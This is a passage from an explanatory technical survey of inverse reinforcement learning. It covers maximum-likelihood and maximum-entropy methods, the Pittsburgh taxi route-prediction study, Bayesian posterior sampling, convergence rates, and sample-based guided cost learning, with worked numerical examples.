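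Step 4 runs into a difficulty, because the ordinary Bellman equation gives each state the value of its best action. When two actions are tied, a tiny change in the weights can switch which one is best, and the slope of the value jumps. Vroman therefore replaces the maximum with an average over the actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities:

V(s) = Σ_a P(a|s) Q(s,a)

This average changes smoothly with the weights, so we can differentiate it. Using it also changes what the model assumes about the person's later choices. The table gives the value, with β = 1, of standing at the station for the commuter from the earlier sections, whose two routes are worth −10 and −12.

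| Assumption about later choices | Value of the station | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses perfectly | −10.00 | Ramachandran and Amir |
| The person chooses noisily, and the noise is error | −10.24 | Vroman |
| The person chooses noisily, for reasons the observer can't see | −9.87 | Rust |

Vroman's smoothing thus treats the noise as "pure error", although Vroman adopted it for mathematical convenience. It lacks one advantage of Rust's equation, which has exactly one solution that repeated calculation always reaches. Vroman left open whether the averaged version always converges over an unlimited horizon, and ran it for a fixed number of steps.

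The gradient has a simple form if the person chooses perfectly after the current step. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the expected discounted total of each feature after each action, written Φ_k(s,a) for feature k. A single recorded action contributes

β ( Φ_k(s,a) − Σ_b P(b|s) Φ_k(s,b) )

to the slope for weight k. The first term is how much of the feature the person's action led to, and the second is how much the current weights predicted. If the commuter keeps choosing routes with less traffic than the model predicts, the algorithm makes the weight on traffic more negative.

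### An apple now or a cake later

Suppose a person can take an apple now or walk on to a cake one step later. Anyone who leaves the apple has to walk on, so there is no second decision, and the three assumptions in the table above all give the same answer. The apple is worth 1, the cake is worth an unknown θ, and γ is 0.9, so

Q(apple) = 1

Q(walk on) = 0.9 θ

The person chooses the cake 7 times in 10. If p is the predicted probability of choosing the cake, the slope of the log-likelihood is 0.9β(7 − 10p).

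With β = 1 and a first guess of θ = 0, the model predicts the cake only 27% of the time and the slope is 3.88. Multiplying the slope by a step size of 0.3 moves θ to 1.16. The next three rounds give 1.67, 1.88 and 1.97, and the steps keep shrinking as the prediction approaches 70%. The exact answer comes from setting p to 0.7:

β(0.9 θ − 1) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847

The estimate of θ therefore depends on the β that the observer assumes.

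| Assumed β | Estimate of θ | Rough 95% interval | Predicted share choosing a cake three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.55 to 3.56 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.83 to 2.33 | 58% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 1.00 to 1.60 | 43% |

All three rows fit the ten choices equally well. In the commuter example, β only changed the scale of the estimated weights. Here the apple fixes the scale, so β changes the estimate of how much better the cake is than the apple, from about twice as good in the first row to 30% better in the last. A nearly perfect chooser who still takes the apple three times in ten must be almost indifferent between the two options, so as β grows, the estimate for the cake falls towards 1/0.9, or about 1.11, where the options are equally good.

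The assumed β also determines how certain the estimate looks. With the same data, the interval for β = 5 is a fifth as wide as the interval for β = 1.

The last column shows how an observer could find out which β is right. The rows make different predictions for a cake three steps away, and at β = 5 the person should prefer the apple. Enough choices at both delays would determine θ and β together, provided the apple really is worth 1 and γ really is 0.9. (Researchers have since estimated β from people's choices in several ways.)

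### Tests on grids

Vroman first illustrates the algorithm on a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. A single demonstration follows one of the shortest paths to the goal and misses the puddles. The algorithm gives the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower reward than dry ground. Under these rewards, the demonstrated path has a probability of 0.166. Several equally short paths cross puddles, so the maximum-likelihood explanation is that the person avoided them on purpose. This could easily be wrong, because it is based on only one path.

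Vroman's main comparison tested seven algorithms with increasing numbers of demonstrations on a grid of 16 by 16 squares, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The grid was divided into 16 large blocks, and the reward depended only on the block. With enough demonstrations, the policies from maximum likelihood and from policy matching, an earlier gradient method, collected the most reward. But the true reward in this test was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the algorithms had.

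Another test uses an environment with ten states, where only a state that is both red and striped has a reward. No pair of weights on "red" and "striped" can make the right first move the best one, and the maximum-likelihood method did worse than choosing at random. When Vroman replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree, which can represent "red and striped", the same kind of gradient search found the right behaviour from a few demonstrations.

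### Sorting demonstrations by intention

A driver may be hurrying to a meeting one day and going shopping the next. A single reward fitted to both trips would describe neither one well, and recordings are rarely labelled with the purpose of the trip. The 2011 paper used expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with missing parts, to infer the labels and the rewards together.

The observer chooses how many groups to use and gives each a random reward and a share of the demonstrations. The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group, which is proportional to the group's share times the likelihood of the demonstration under the group's reward. It then re-estimates each group's reward by maximum likelihood, weighting each demonstration by its probability of belonging to that group.

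For example, suppose one group of people chooses the cake 90% of the time and another, equally large, chooses it 20% of the time. If someone takes the cake three times out of four, the likelihood of those choices is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 in the first group and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 in the second, so the probability that the person belongs to the first group is about 92%. When the algorithm estimates each group's rewards again, it gives these four choices a weight of 0.92 in the first group and 0.08 in the second.

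Vroman tested the method on 12 paths through the puddle grid, five from a simulated walker who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm could use up to five groups. It found two distinct policies, which the other three groups duplicated, and sorted the unambiguous paths correctly.

A harder test used a driving simulator. One person drove 12 times, three times in each of four styles that differed in whether the driver hit other cars and whether they minded leaving the road. The algorithm grouped the drives, then used the groups to choose a policy after seeing a further drive by the "student", who avoided collisions but didn't mind going off-road. On average, the resulting policy fell short of the student's own by 0.32 with maximum likelihood as the inner method, and by 0.44 with a close relative, maximum causal entropy. Fitting a single reward to all 12 drives gave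 a shortfall of 1.45, and four of the five other inner methods did worse than that, even with the grouping. Maximum likelihood's better result makes sense because the second step of expectation-maximisation requires the reward with the highest likelihood, and the other methods were optimising something else.

The observer has to choose the number of groups, and the search can get stuck at a local optimum. Later Bayesian methods infer the number of groups from the data. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How divide the individual observations into groups, so that several simple rewards can explain what would otherwise need one complicated reward.

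### Likelihood against squared error

Neu and Szepesvári (2007) introduced policy matching in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. Like maximum likelihood, it adjusts a reward until the resulting policy resembles the demonstrator's, but it measures the mismatch by squared error instead of likelihood. It did as well as maximum likelihood on Vroman's large grid. Ratia and colleagues compared both methods with MWAL, which uses feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's method does.

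The most revealing test was a sailing problem where a boat must reach a goal quickly in a changing wind. Each move carries a penalty of 1 to 4 depending on the wind, plus 3 for changing tack, except that sailing straight into the wind carries a penalty of 100,000. Ratia and colleagues gave each method 5,120 simulated demonstrations and ran it in three versions. The first computed the full gradient by repeated calculation. The second assumed that a small change in the weights leaves the best policy unchanged, and the third looked only one step ahead. The expert's average total was −11.76.

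| | Full gradient | Unchanged policy | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | −11.76 | −11.76 |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | −2,035 | −416 |
| MWAL | −15,440 | −395 | −16,814 |
| Time for maximum likelihood | 332 s | 53 s | 35 s |

The large losses came from a few moves into the wind, which barely affect how often a policy agrees with the expert. Policy matching with the one-step gradient and maximum likelihood with the unchanged-policy gradient both agreed with the expert in 93.91% of states, but one lost about 35 times as much as the other.

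Ratia and colleagues found that policy matching got stuck at poor solutions more often on their grid problems. A likely reason is the shape of the two scores. Suppose there are two actions, and the current weights give the recorded one a probability of 0.001. The log-likelihood then has a slope of about 1 with respect to the gap between the (scaled) Q-values, but the squared error has a slope of about 0.002. So a search using squared error barely corrects the weights when they make the recorded action very unlikely, which is when they need the largest correction.

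Maximum likelihood is almost as accurate with the shortcuts. Where one action is clearly best, a tiny change in the weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the second version loses little accuracy. The one-step version is cruder, and its success may depend on these problems being simple.

### When a full posterior is worth its cost

Using a posterior changes little in the apple and cake example. If β is 1 and every θ from 0 to 5 is equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean is about 2.17, close to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 2.05. The posterior also gives a probability of about 9% that the apple is the better option. A machine that had to fetch one of the two would bring the cake under either method.

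That 9% is useful if the machine can ask a question before acting, or if a wrong choice would do serious harm. In 2009 Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano published an algorithm that finds the state where the person's action is most uncertain under the posterior and requests a demonstration there. Ratia and colleagues also credit their paper with the gradient method for maximum likelihood.

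The posterior is also useful when very different rewards explain the same behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where a simulated expert avoids a dangerous square and heads for a goal that ends the episode. The goal's true reward is 10, but the demonstrations are also consistent with a mildly negative reward there, if the other squares are unpleasant too and the expert heads for the goal only to end the episode. A single estimate would hide this second explanation, under which the machine should act quite differently if it is later used in a place with another exit.

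With many demonstrations and a machine that will work in the same environment, the maximum-likelihood estimate is usually good enough and far cheaper. PolicyWalk has to find the optimal Q-values for each proposed reward, often thousands of times. ValueWalk, the algorithm that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, reverses the calculation. It proposes Q-values and works out which reward would produce them:

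R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the largest Q-value in the next state, or a smooth approximation to it. The algorithm doesn't need to solve a planning problem, because the proposed Q-values already account for future rewards. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so the sampler can use the slope of the posterior to make long jumps to other probable rewards instead of small random steps. The table shows the seconds needed for each effectively independent sample.

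| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with the slope-following sampler | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. The better sampler accounts for a factor of 13 and the reversed calculation for a further factor of 24.

Bajgar and colleagues also extended ValueWalk to environments with continuous states, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. They compared it there with AVRIL, a 2021 method that assumes a simple shape for the posterior and keeps only one estimate of the Q-values. Both methods nearly matched the expert with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk did so with fewer. On the small grid, AVRIL's posterior was much too narrow and gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal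 and the dangerous square. On the continuous tasks, however, AVRIL took one to five minutes, while ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours.

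## Maximum entropy and its equivalence to maximum likelihood, from 2008

Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a machine does as well as a demonstrator if it matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. But many policies can match the same feature expectations, and their method gives no reason to prefer one of them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the behaviour that assumes least about the person beyond those expectations. This leads to a Boltzmann rule for whole trajectories instead of single actions, and its weights are the ones that maximum likelihood selects. The 2008 formula works well when actions have predictable results. When results are random, it wrongly treats people as risk-seeking, a fault that a second paper corrected in 2010.

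### The behaviour that assumes least

Suppose a commuter has three routes home, which take 8, 9 and 10 minutes, and the observer knows only that the commuter's walks average 8.8 minutes. The commuter could get that average by taking the 8-minute route on 60% of evenings and the 10-minute route on the rest, or by taking the 8-minute route on 20% of evenings and the 9-minute route on the rest. But in each case the commuter never takes one of the routes, and an average of 8.8 minutes is no evidence for that.

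The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy in 1957. In such cases, it selects the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts. Entropy, −Σ P ln P, measures this uncertainty. It is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely.

| Explanation | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the middle route | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.67 |
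| Never the longest route | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 44% | 32% | 24% | 1.07 |

To find the last row in general, write f(ζ) for the feature totals of a trajectory ζ, and f̃ for their average over the demonstrations. We want the distribution P that maximises the entropy, subject to two constraints: its average feature totals must equal f̃, and its probabilities must add up to one. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, θ to the first and λ to the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

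−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ′ exp(θ·f(ζ′))

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to complete trajectories. The multipliers θ, introduced only to enforce the averages, serve as reward weights, since θ·f(ζ) is the total reward of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e. For the commuter, θ is −0.305 per minute, so each extra minute makes a route about 26% less likely.

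The choice also protects the observer against bad predictions. A common penalty for a prediction is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The maximum-entropy row has an average log loss of 1.07 under every distribution that averages 8.8 minutes, because its log-probabilities depend only on the minutes walked. Each of the other rows rules out a route, and its loss would be infinite if the commuter took that route.

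### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Now suppose instead that the observer assumes from the start that trajectories follow the formula above, and looks for the weights that make the recorded ones most probable. The average log-likelihood per trajectory is

ℓ(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the average feature total that the weights predict, so the gradient is

∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ)

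or demonstrated features minus predicted features. It is zero exactly when the two match, which was the constraint in the entropy problem. The two problems therefore have the same solution. For the commuter, a starting guess of θ = 0 predicts an average of 9 minutes. The gradient is 8.8 − 9 = −0.2, so the search makes the weight on walking more negative until it reaches −0.305. (The slope of 8 − 10p for the ten evenings in the first section was an instance of the same formula, with 8 park evenings observed and 10p predicted.)

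When each action has only one possible result, this log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one where a search could get stuck. At the global maximum, the model's expected feature counts match those in the demonstrations, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here.

The equivalence also shows that the entropy argument assumes a specific model of how the person behaves, even though it seems to avoid such assumptions. The learned weights describe the person's reward only if that model is roughly right.

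Exact matching can produce infinite weights when the sample is small. If the commuter took the 8-minute route on every recorded evening, the weight on walking would go to minus infinity, as the estimate did for ten park evenings out of ten. Ziebart and colleagues draw on a 2006 result by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire, who showed that requiring only an approximate match is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of the weights. This penalty is in turn equivalent to the Laplace prior that Ramachandran and Amir had used.

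### A fork with three exits

Scoring whole trajectories gives different predictions from scoring one action at a time. Suppose a corridor forks, with one exit on the left branch and two on the right. Each exit has a reward of 1, and β is 1. The three paths have equal rewards, so the maximum-entropy formula gives each exit a probability of 1/3.

Ramachandran and Amir's rule uses optimal Q-values. Both branches have an optimal Q-value of 1, so the person goes left half the time and takes each of the two right-hand exits a quarter of the time.

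Soft Q-values give the same answer as the trajectory formula. The value of standing at the right-hand junction is ln(e¹ + e¹) = 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, and this is also the soft Q-value of turning right. The probability of turning right is therefore

e^1.69 / (e^1.69 + e¹) = 2/3

and each right-hand exit gets half of that. This works in any environment without random outcomes, because exp(V(s)) is then the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths that start from s. Choosing step by step in proportion to these sums gives each path its correct share of the total.

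The table also shows what happens if the right-hand exits are better than the left one.

| | Left exit | Each right-hand exit |
|---|---|---|
| All exits worth 1, optimal Q-values | 50% | 25% |
| All exits worth 1, soft Q-values | 33% | 33% |
| Right-hand exits worth 1.5, optimal Q-values | 38% | 31% |
| Right-hand exits worth 1.5, soft Q-values | 23% | 38% |

In the third row, the worst exit is the most probable one, because the two better exits split the probability of turning right and neither is compared directly with the exit on the left. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the problem with a map of three equally good routes from A to B. The optimal-Q rule gives the routes one set of probabilities for the outward trip and another for the return, because the forks come in different places. Researchers who build models for labelling sequences of words already knew this effect as label bias.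 It gives too little probability to paths through parts of the map with many branches.

The bias carries over to the inferred rewards. Suppose a person uses the left exit half the time and each right-hand exit a quarter of the time, and the observer knows that the right-hand exits are worth 1. With optimal Q-values, the left exit must also be worth 1. With soft Q-values, it must be worth 1.69, to make up for the extra option on the right. Both models fit the record perfectly, but the observer could tell them apart by locking one of the right-hand exits. The optimal-Q model predicts the person will still go left half the time, while the soft model predicts two thirds of the time.

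Debreu's objection applies again because the soft model counts paths. If the left exit is a double door and the map lists each door separately, the left side's share rises from a third to a half. So the soft model's predictions depend on what the observer counts as a separate path, while the optimal-Q model's predictions depend on where the forks are. If all three exits were at a single junction, the two models would make the same predictions.

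### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to learn how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and over 900,000 actions (transitions between segments). A turn reliably leads to the next street, so the model has no random outcomes.

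The researchers divided the data into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and used a fifth of the rest for training and the remaining 7,403 for testing. Each route had 22 features: the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of times the driver went straight on or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. The same weights applied to all drivers and destinations. To save time, they compared each recorded route with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives instead of every possible path.

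Given the start and end of a test trip, each method had to predict the route.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Optimal Q-values, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Optimal Q-values, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
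| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method, looks for weights under which the recorded route beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and it works poorly when no weights make the recorded route the best. The two optimal-Q rows use the same learned weights. One takes the most probable route under the model and the other takes the route with the lowest total cost, and these can differ because of label bias.

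All of maximum entropy's advantages were statistically significant, but the improvement in route prediction over the optimal-Q model was only one or two percentage points. The difference in log-probability is more impressive, since it means that the real route was typically about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. (The caption of the results table gives this measure for held-out trips, though the text refers to training trips.)

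The learned weights can be read as penalties in seconds, including a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes with many short streets. These penalties predict routes well, but the study had no separate measure of what the drivers wanted, so we can't confirm that they minded short streets or hard turns for their own sake.

An observer can also use the model to infer where a driver is going. For each possible destination, the observer multiplies how well the route so far fits a trip there by how common that destination is. A cab heading west is unlikely to be on its way to an address in the east, because that would be an inefficient way to begin the trip. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), used the same kind of data to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed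 trip.

### Why the 2008 formula favours gambles

In many environments the person controls only the action, and chance decides the result. For these, Ziebart and colleagues started with an exact but impractical formula. It imagines that every random outcome is fixed in advance, applies the formula for predictable environments, and averages over all the possible sets of outcomes. They then simplified it by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set. The result is

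P(ζ) ≈ [ exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ) ] × Π_t P(s_t+1|s_t,a_t)

where the product is the probability of the random outcomes along the path.

To see what goes wrong, suppose a person can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 4 or −4 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 should take it about 27% of the time. The 2008 formula instead compares the sums of exp(reward) over the paths that begin with each action:

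sure reward: e¹ ≈ 2.7

gamble: ½ e⁴ + ½ e⁻⁴ ≈ 27.3

It therefore predicts that the person will gamble 91% of the time. The exponential gives the good outcome a large weight and the bad one almost none.

An observer who used this formula to infer rewards would make the opposite error. If the person gambles 27% of the time, and the observer knows every reward except the prize for winning, the observer would estimate the prize at 0.68, when its real value is 4. The formula treats people as risk-seeking, so the observer would attribute the person's caution to a small prize.

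*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) explains that the formula treats people as if they could choose the random outcome by accepting a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. For a coin toss, the penalty is ln 2, about 0.69. Winning the gamble is then worth 4 − 0.69 = 3.31, the logarithm of the 27.3 above.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) proved that the 2008 formula is nonetheless the exact solution to a well-defined problem. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the features, the formula gives the one closest to what the environment's dynamics alone would produce. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities under the two distributions. The problem allows the solution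 to change the odds of random events as well as the person's choices. In the example, the formula implies that a person who gambles wins 99.97% of the time.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that the algorithm published in 2008 computes the gradient of this model only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In the gamble, for example, the algorithm predicts features using the true odds of 50% instead of the model's 99.97%. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards more accurately in their experiments, but it fits the same model, so it doesn't remove the preference for gambles.

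### Causal entropy

The 2010 paper replaced the entropy of the whole trajectory with causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in the person's actions, given what the person knew at the time:

H = Σ_t E[ −ln π(a_t|s_t) ]

Here π is the policy, and the random outcomes keep their true probabilities. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a trajectory into a part from the actions and a part from the environment. Maximising the total entropy favours actions with uncertain results, so an action that leads to a fair coin toss gets a bonus of ln 2 whatever the person wants. Causal entropy leaves out the environment's part. That part is zero when the environment has no randomness, as in the taxi study, so using causal entropy makes no difference there.

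The policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the features is easiest to find by working backwards. At the last decision, with θ again as the multipliers, the problem in each state is to choose action probabilities that maximise

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − Σ_a π(a) ln π(a)

where Q(a) is the reward of action a. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to one, gives π(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)). Substituting this back in gives a maximum of V = ln Σ_b exp(Q(b)). One step earlier, each action brings its own reward plus γ times the average V of the states it may lead to, and the same problem repeats. The values therefore follow Rust's soft Bellman equation with β = 1, and the answer is a softmax over soft Q-values:

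π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

For the gamble, the equation averages the outcomes before taking the exponential, so Q(gamble) = 0 and the predicted probability is the correct 27%.

Ziebart and colleagues also extend the guarantee against bad predictions to the setting where the person learns the outcomes one at a time. Among all policies consistent with the observed features, theirs has the smallest worst-case log loss. The derivation assumes that some policy can produce the demonstrated averages and that every action has a positive probability. A small sample can violate the first condition. For example, if each gamble has at most an even chance of winning and a person wins all three they take, no policy can match that record on average.

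The 2010 paper compared the two approaches in a simulated chase, with three players on a four-by-four grid. Each player's attempts to move succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1, and each player liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. In some games, a player being chased helped the pursuer corner someone else. Across six sets of abilities and preferences, the causal version consistently predicted the players' actions better than a version that treated random outcomes as the 2008 method did. The simulated players planned perfectly for a randomly chosen number of steps ahead, so their behaviour didn't follow the rule that the causal model assumes.

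Another simulation involved a mechanic who tests and replaces parts of a car that won't start. The mechanic might want to save the owner money, finish quickly or make a profit. Even with a tenth of the training data, the causal model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on how often each action had followed in the past.

In a third test, the researchers recorded five flights of a simulated helicopter whose controller was meant to make it hover but chose its actions noisily. They inferred a cost function from the flights and computed the best controller for it. The new controller did at least as well as the noisy one on the true costs, and often better. Inferring a reward can therefore improve on copying if the noise is error, as it was here because the researchers had added it themselves.

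### The backward and forward passes

The gradient is still demonstrated features minus predicted features, but computing the prediction by listing every trajectory is impractical. A person who makes 30 two-way decisions can follow about a billion paths. The algorithm instead makes two passes through time, each of which takes only 30 steps in this case.

The backward pass works out how the person would act under the current weights:

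1. At the last step, set the soft Q-value of each action to its reward.
2. Compute V for each state from the soft Q-values there, and set the probability of each action to exp(Q − V).
3. Move one step earlier. Set the soft Q-value of each action to its reward plus γ times the average V of the states it may lead to, and return to step 2 until the first step is done.

The forward pass works out where that behaviour leads:

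1. Start with the probability of each starting state.
2. Multiply by the action probabilities to find how often the person takes each action in each state, and add the resulting features to a running total, discounting later steps by γ.
3. Multiply by the transition probabilities to find the probability of each state at the next step, and return to step 2 until the last step.

The algorithm subtracts this running total, which is its prediction, from the demonstrated features and moves the weights a small distance in the direction of the difference. It repeats both passes until the difference is close to zero. If the task has no fixed end, the backward pass instead repeats until the values stop changing.

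Each update requires solving the whole decision problem again, as in Rust's nested algorithm. Gleave and Toyer point out that the likelihood version of the method doesn't need the reward to be a weighted sum of features. For other reward functions, such as neural networks, the slope of the reward with respect to each parameter replaces the features. The entropy argument then no longer applies, but the method still seems to work well.

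### The part of the likelihood that comes from luck

With random outcomes and limited data, matching features and maximising likelihood can give different answers. To see why, take a task with a fixed starting state, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The log-probability of each recorded action is Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is the reward plus the average V of the next state. Adding these up along a trajectory, most of the terms cancel, leaving

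ln P(actions) = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s₁) − Σ_t ( V(s_t+1) − E[V(s_t+1)|s_t,a_t] )

The first two terms compare the reward the person collected with the best anyone could expect from the start, counting the entropy bonus. The gradient of these two terms alone is the demonstrated features minus the predicted features. The last sum corrects for luck by adding up how much better the states the person reached were than the average result of the same actions.

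Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this decomposition to show when the two methods agree. They call the version without the correction min-max inverse reinforcement learning. For each candidate reward, it finds the policy that beats the demonstrator by the most, including the entropy bonus, then picks the reward that makes this advantage smallest. The two methods are exactly equivalent if the result of every action is certain, because there is no luck to correct for. They are also equivalent with unlimited data, because luck averages out to zero. Neither result requires the demonstrator to follow the Boltzmann rule or the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

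Maximum likelihood and the min-max version give different estimates for the gamble. Suppose a person faces the choice 100 times, gambles 27 times and wins 15 of those gambles, slightly more than the expected 13.5. The observer again knows everything except the value of the prize, which is really 4. The likelihood depends only on the 27 decisions to gamble and gives an estimate of 4.01. The min-max version matches the number of wins. Because half of all gambles are expected to win, 15 wins correspond to 30 gambles, so the person's luck raises the estimate to 4.31, as if they wanted the prize more.

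Maximum likelihood looks clearly better here, but it has a drawback over longer sequences. The min-max objective is convex, so a downhill search will reach its minimum. The correction term can destroy this convexity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with an example that has two rooms, X and Y, and two decisions. The person first chooses between going to Y for certain and going to X or Y with equal probability. They then choose between an action whose reward depends on the room and an action that earns nothing. In the single recorded trajectory, the person takes the uncertain option, ends up in Y and takes the action with the reward.

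| Reward in X | Reward in Y | Probability of the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 27.5% |
| −1 | 3 | 19.3% |
| −4 | 2 | 22.8% |

The middle row is halfway between the other two and fits worse than either. A search that starts near the third row may therefore have to make the fit worse before reaching the better explanation in the first row. The example shows that this difficulty can arise, but not that it is common in practice.

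### How fast the error shrinks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in the min-max version, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This measure of error counts a direction more heavily the more it affects behaviour. The excess mismatch between the predicted and actual distributions of trajectories, beyond what the best available weights would leave, falls at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning fell only as 1/√n, so ten times as many demonstrations would shrink them by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 for the new bound on the excess mismatch.

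The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of bounded features, with a limit on the size of the weights. It also assumes that the demonstrations are independent and have a fixed length, and that the observer knows the environment and fixes β in advance. Different sets of weights must predict different behaviour, although this condition can be relaxed by ignoring the combinations of weights that can't be inferred from behaviour. The proof also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which is larger if some combination of weights has little effect on what people do.

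The demonstrations don't have to cover every state, which some earlier results required. The person doesn't have to follow the assumed human model either, but if they don't, the estimate converges at the same rate on the weights that best imitate them, which may be far from what they want.

If the model is right and the environment has no randomness, the error is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by n, and no method can improve on that rate. Copying the person directly has a comparable guarantee, but the error depends on the number of parameters needed to describe the policy. Inferring a reward therefore needs less data when a few weights can explain behaviour that would take many parameters to describe directly, as with the taxi drivers, whose routes over a network of 300,000 road segments were modelled with 22 features.

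Random outcomes make the min-max version less accurate, because luck adds noise to the demonstrated features. After 100 choices in the gambling example, the large-sample standard error of the prize is about 0.45 with maximum likelihood and 0.69 with the min-max version. The min-max version would need about 2.4 times as many choices to be as accurate. Maximising the likelihood is easy in that example because the person makes only one decision at a time. For longer sequences with random outcomes, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can use the data as efficiently as possible and still be guaranteed to find its answer in a reasonable time, even when the environment has only a few states.

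## Rewards represented by neural networks and estimated from large datasets, from 2016

The backward and forward passes of the maximum-entropy method visit every state and have to run again whenever the reward weights change. They also require the probabilities of moving between states. This makes the method practical for a road map but not for a robot arm. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten steps gives 10¹⁴ states. Rawat and Rust explain that the work for one pass grows with the square of the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe a state. The arm's transition probabilities are also impossible to write down, because they depend on friction and on how objects behave when the arm touches them.

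From 2016, researchers replaced the full calculation with estimates from samples of behaviour. They also often replaced weighted features with neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters. The new methods reproduce complicated behaviour well, but the rewards they infer have been less reliable in new situations.

### Estimating the normalising sum from samples

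The hard part of the maximum-entropy likelihood is Z, the sum of exp(reward) over every possible trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from M trajectories τ_j that the robot actually performs:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(r_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

Here q(τ) is the probability that the robot's current controller produces the trajectory τ. Dividing by q(τ), a technique called importance sampling, corrects for the controller producing some trajectories more often than others.

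The estimate of Z can be very poor if the controller rarely produces trajectories with high reward. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with a reward of 0, so Z is about 23,000. If the controller chooses at random, there is about a 90% chance that all of 100 attempts miss the good trajectory, and the estimate is then 1,000. If the good trajectory turns up once, the estimate is about 221,000. With a controller that performs the good trajectory half the time, the typical error after 100 attempts is only about 9%. The ideal controller chooses trajectories in proportion to exp(reward), which is how the model assumes the person behaves.

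Guided cost learning therefore improves the controller and the reward together:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting trajectories to a collection.
2. Adjust the reward network to make the demonstrations more probable, using the collection to estimate Z.
3. Improve the controller a little under the new reward, and return to step 1.

The method doesn't solve the whole decision problem in any round, and it uses the robot's own movements instead of a model of the dynamics. If no sampled trajectory resembles the demonstrations, the network can keep raising their reward, because the estimate of Z stays the same. Finn and colleagues prevented this by adding the demonstrations to the samples. They also penalised rewards that fluctuate quickly along a trajectory.

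They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm by hand.

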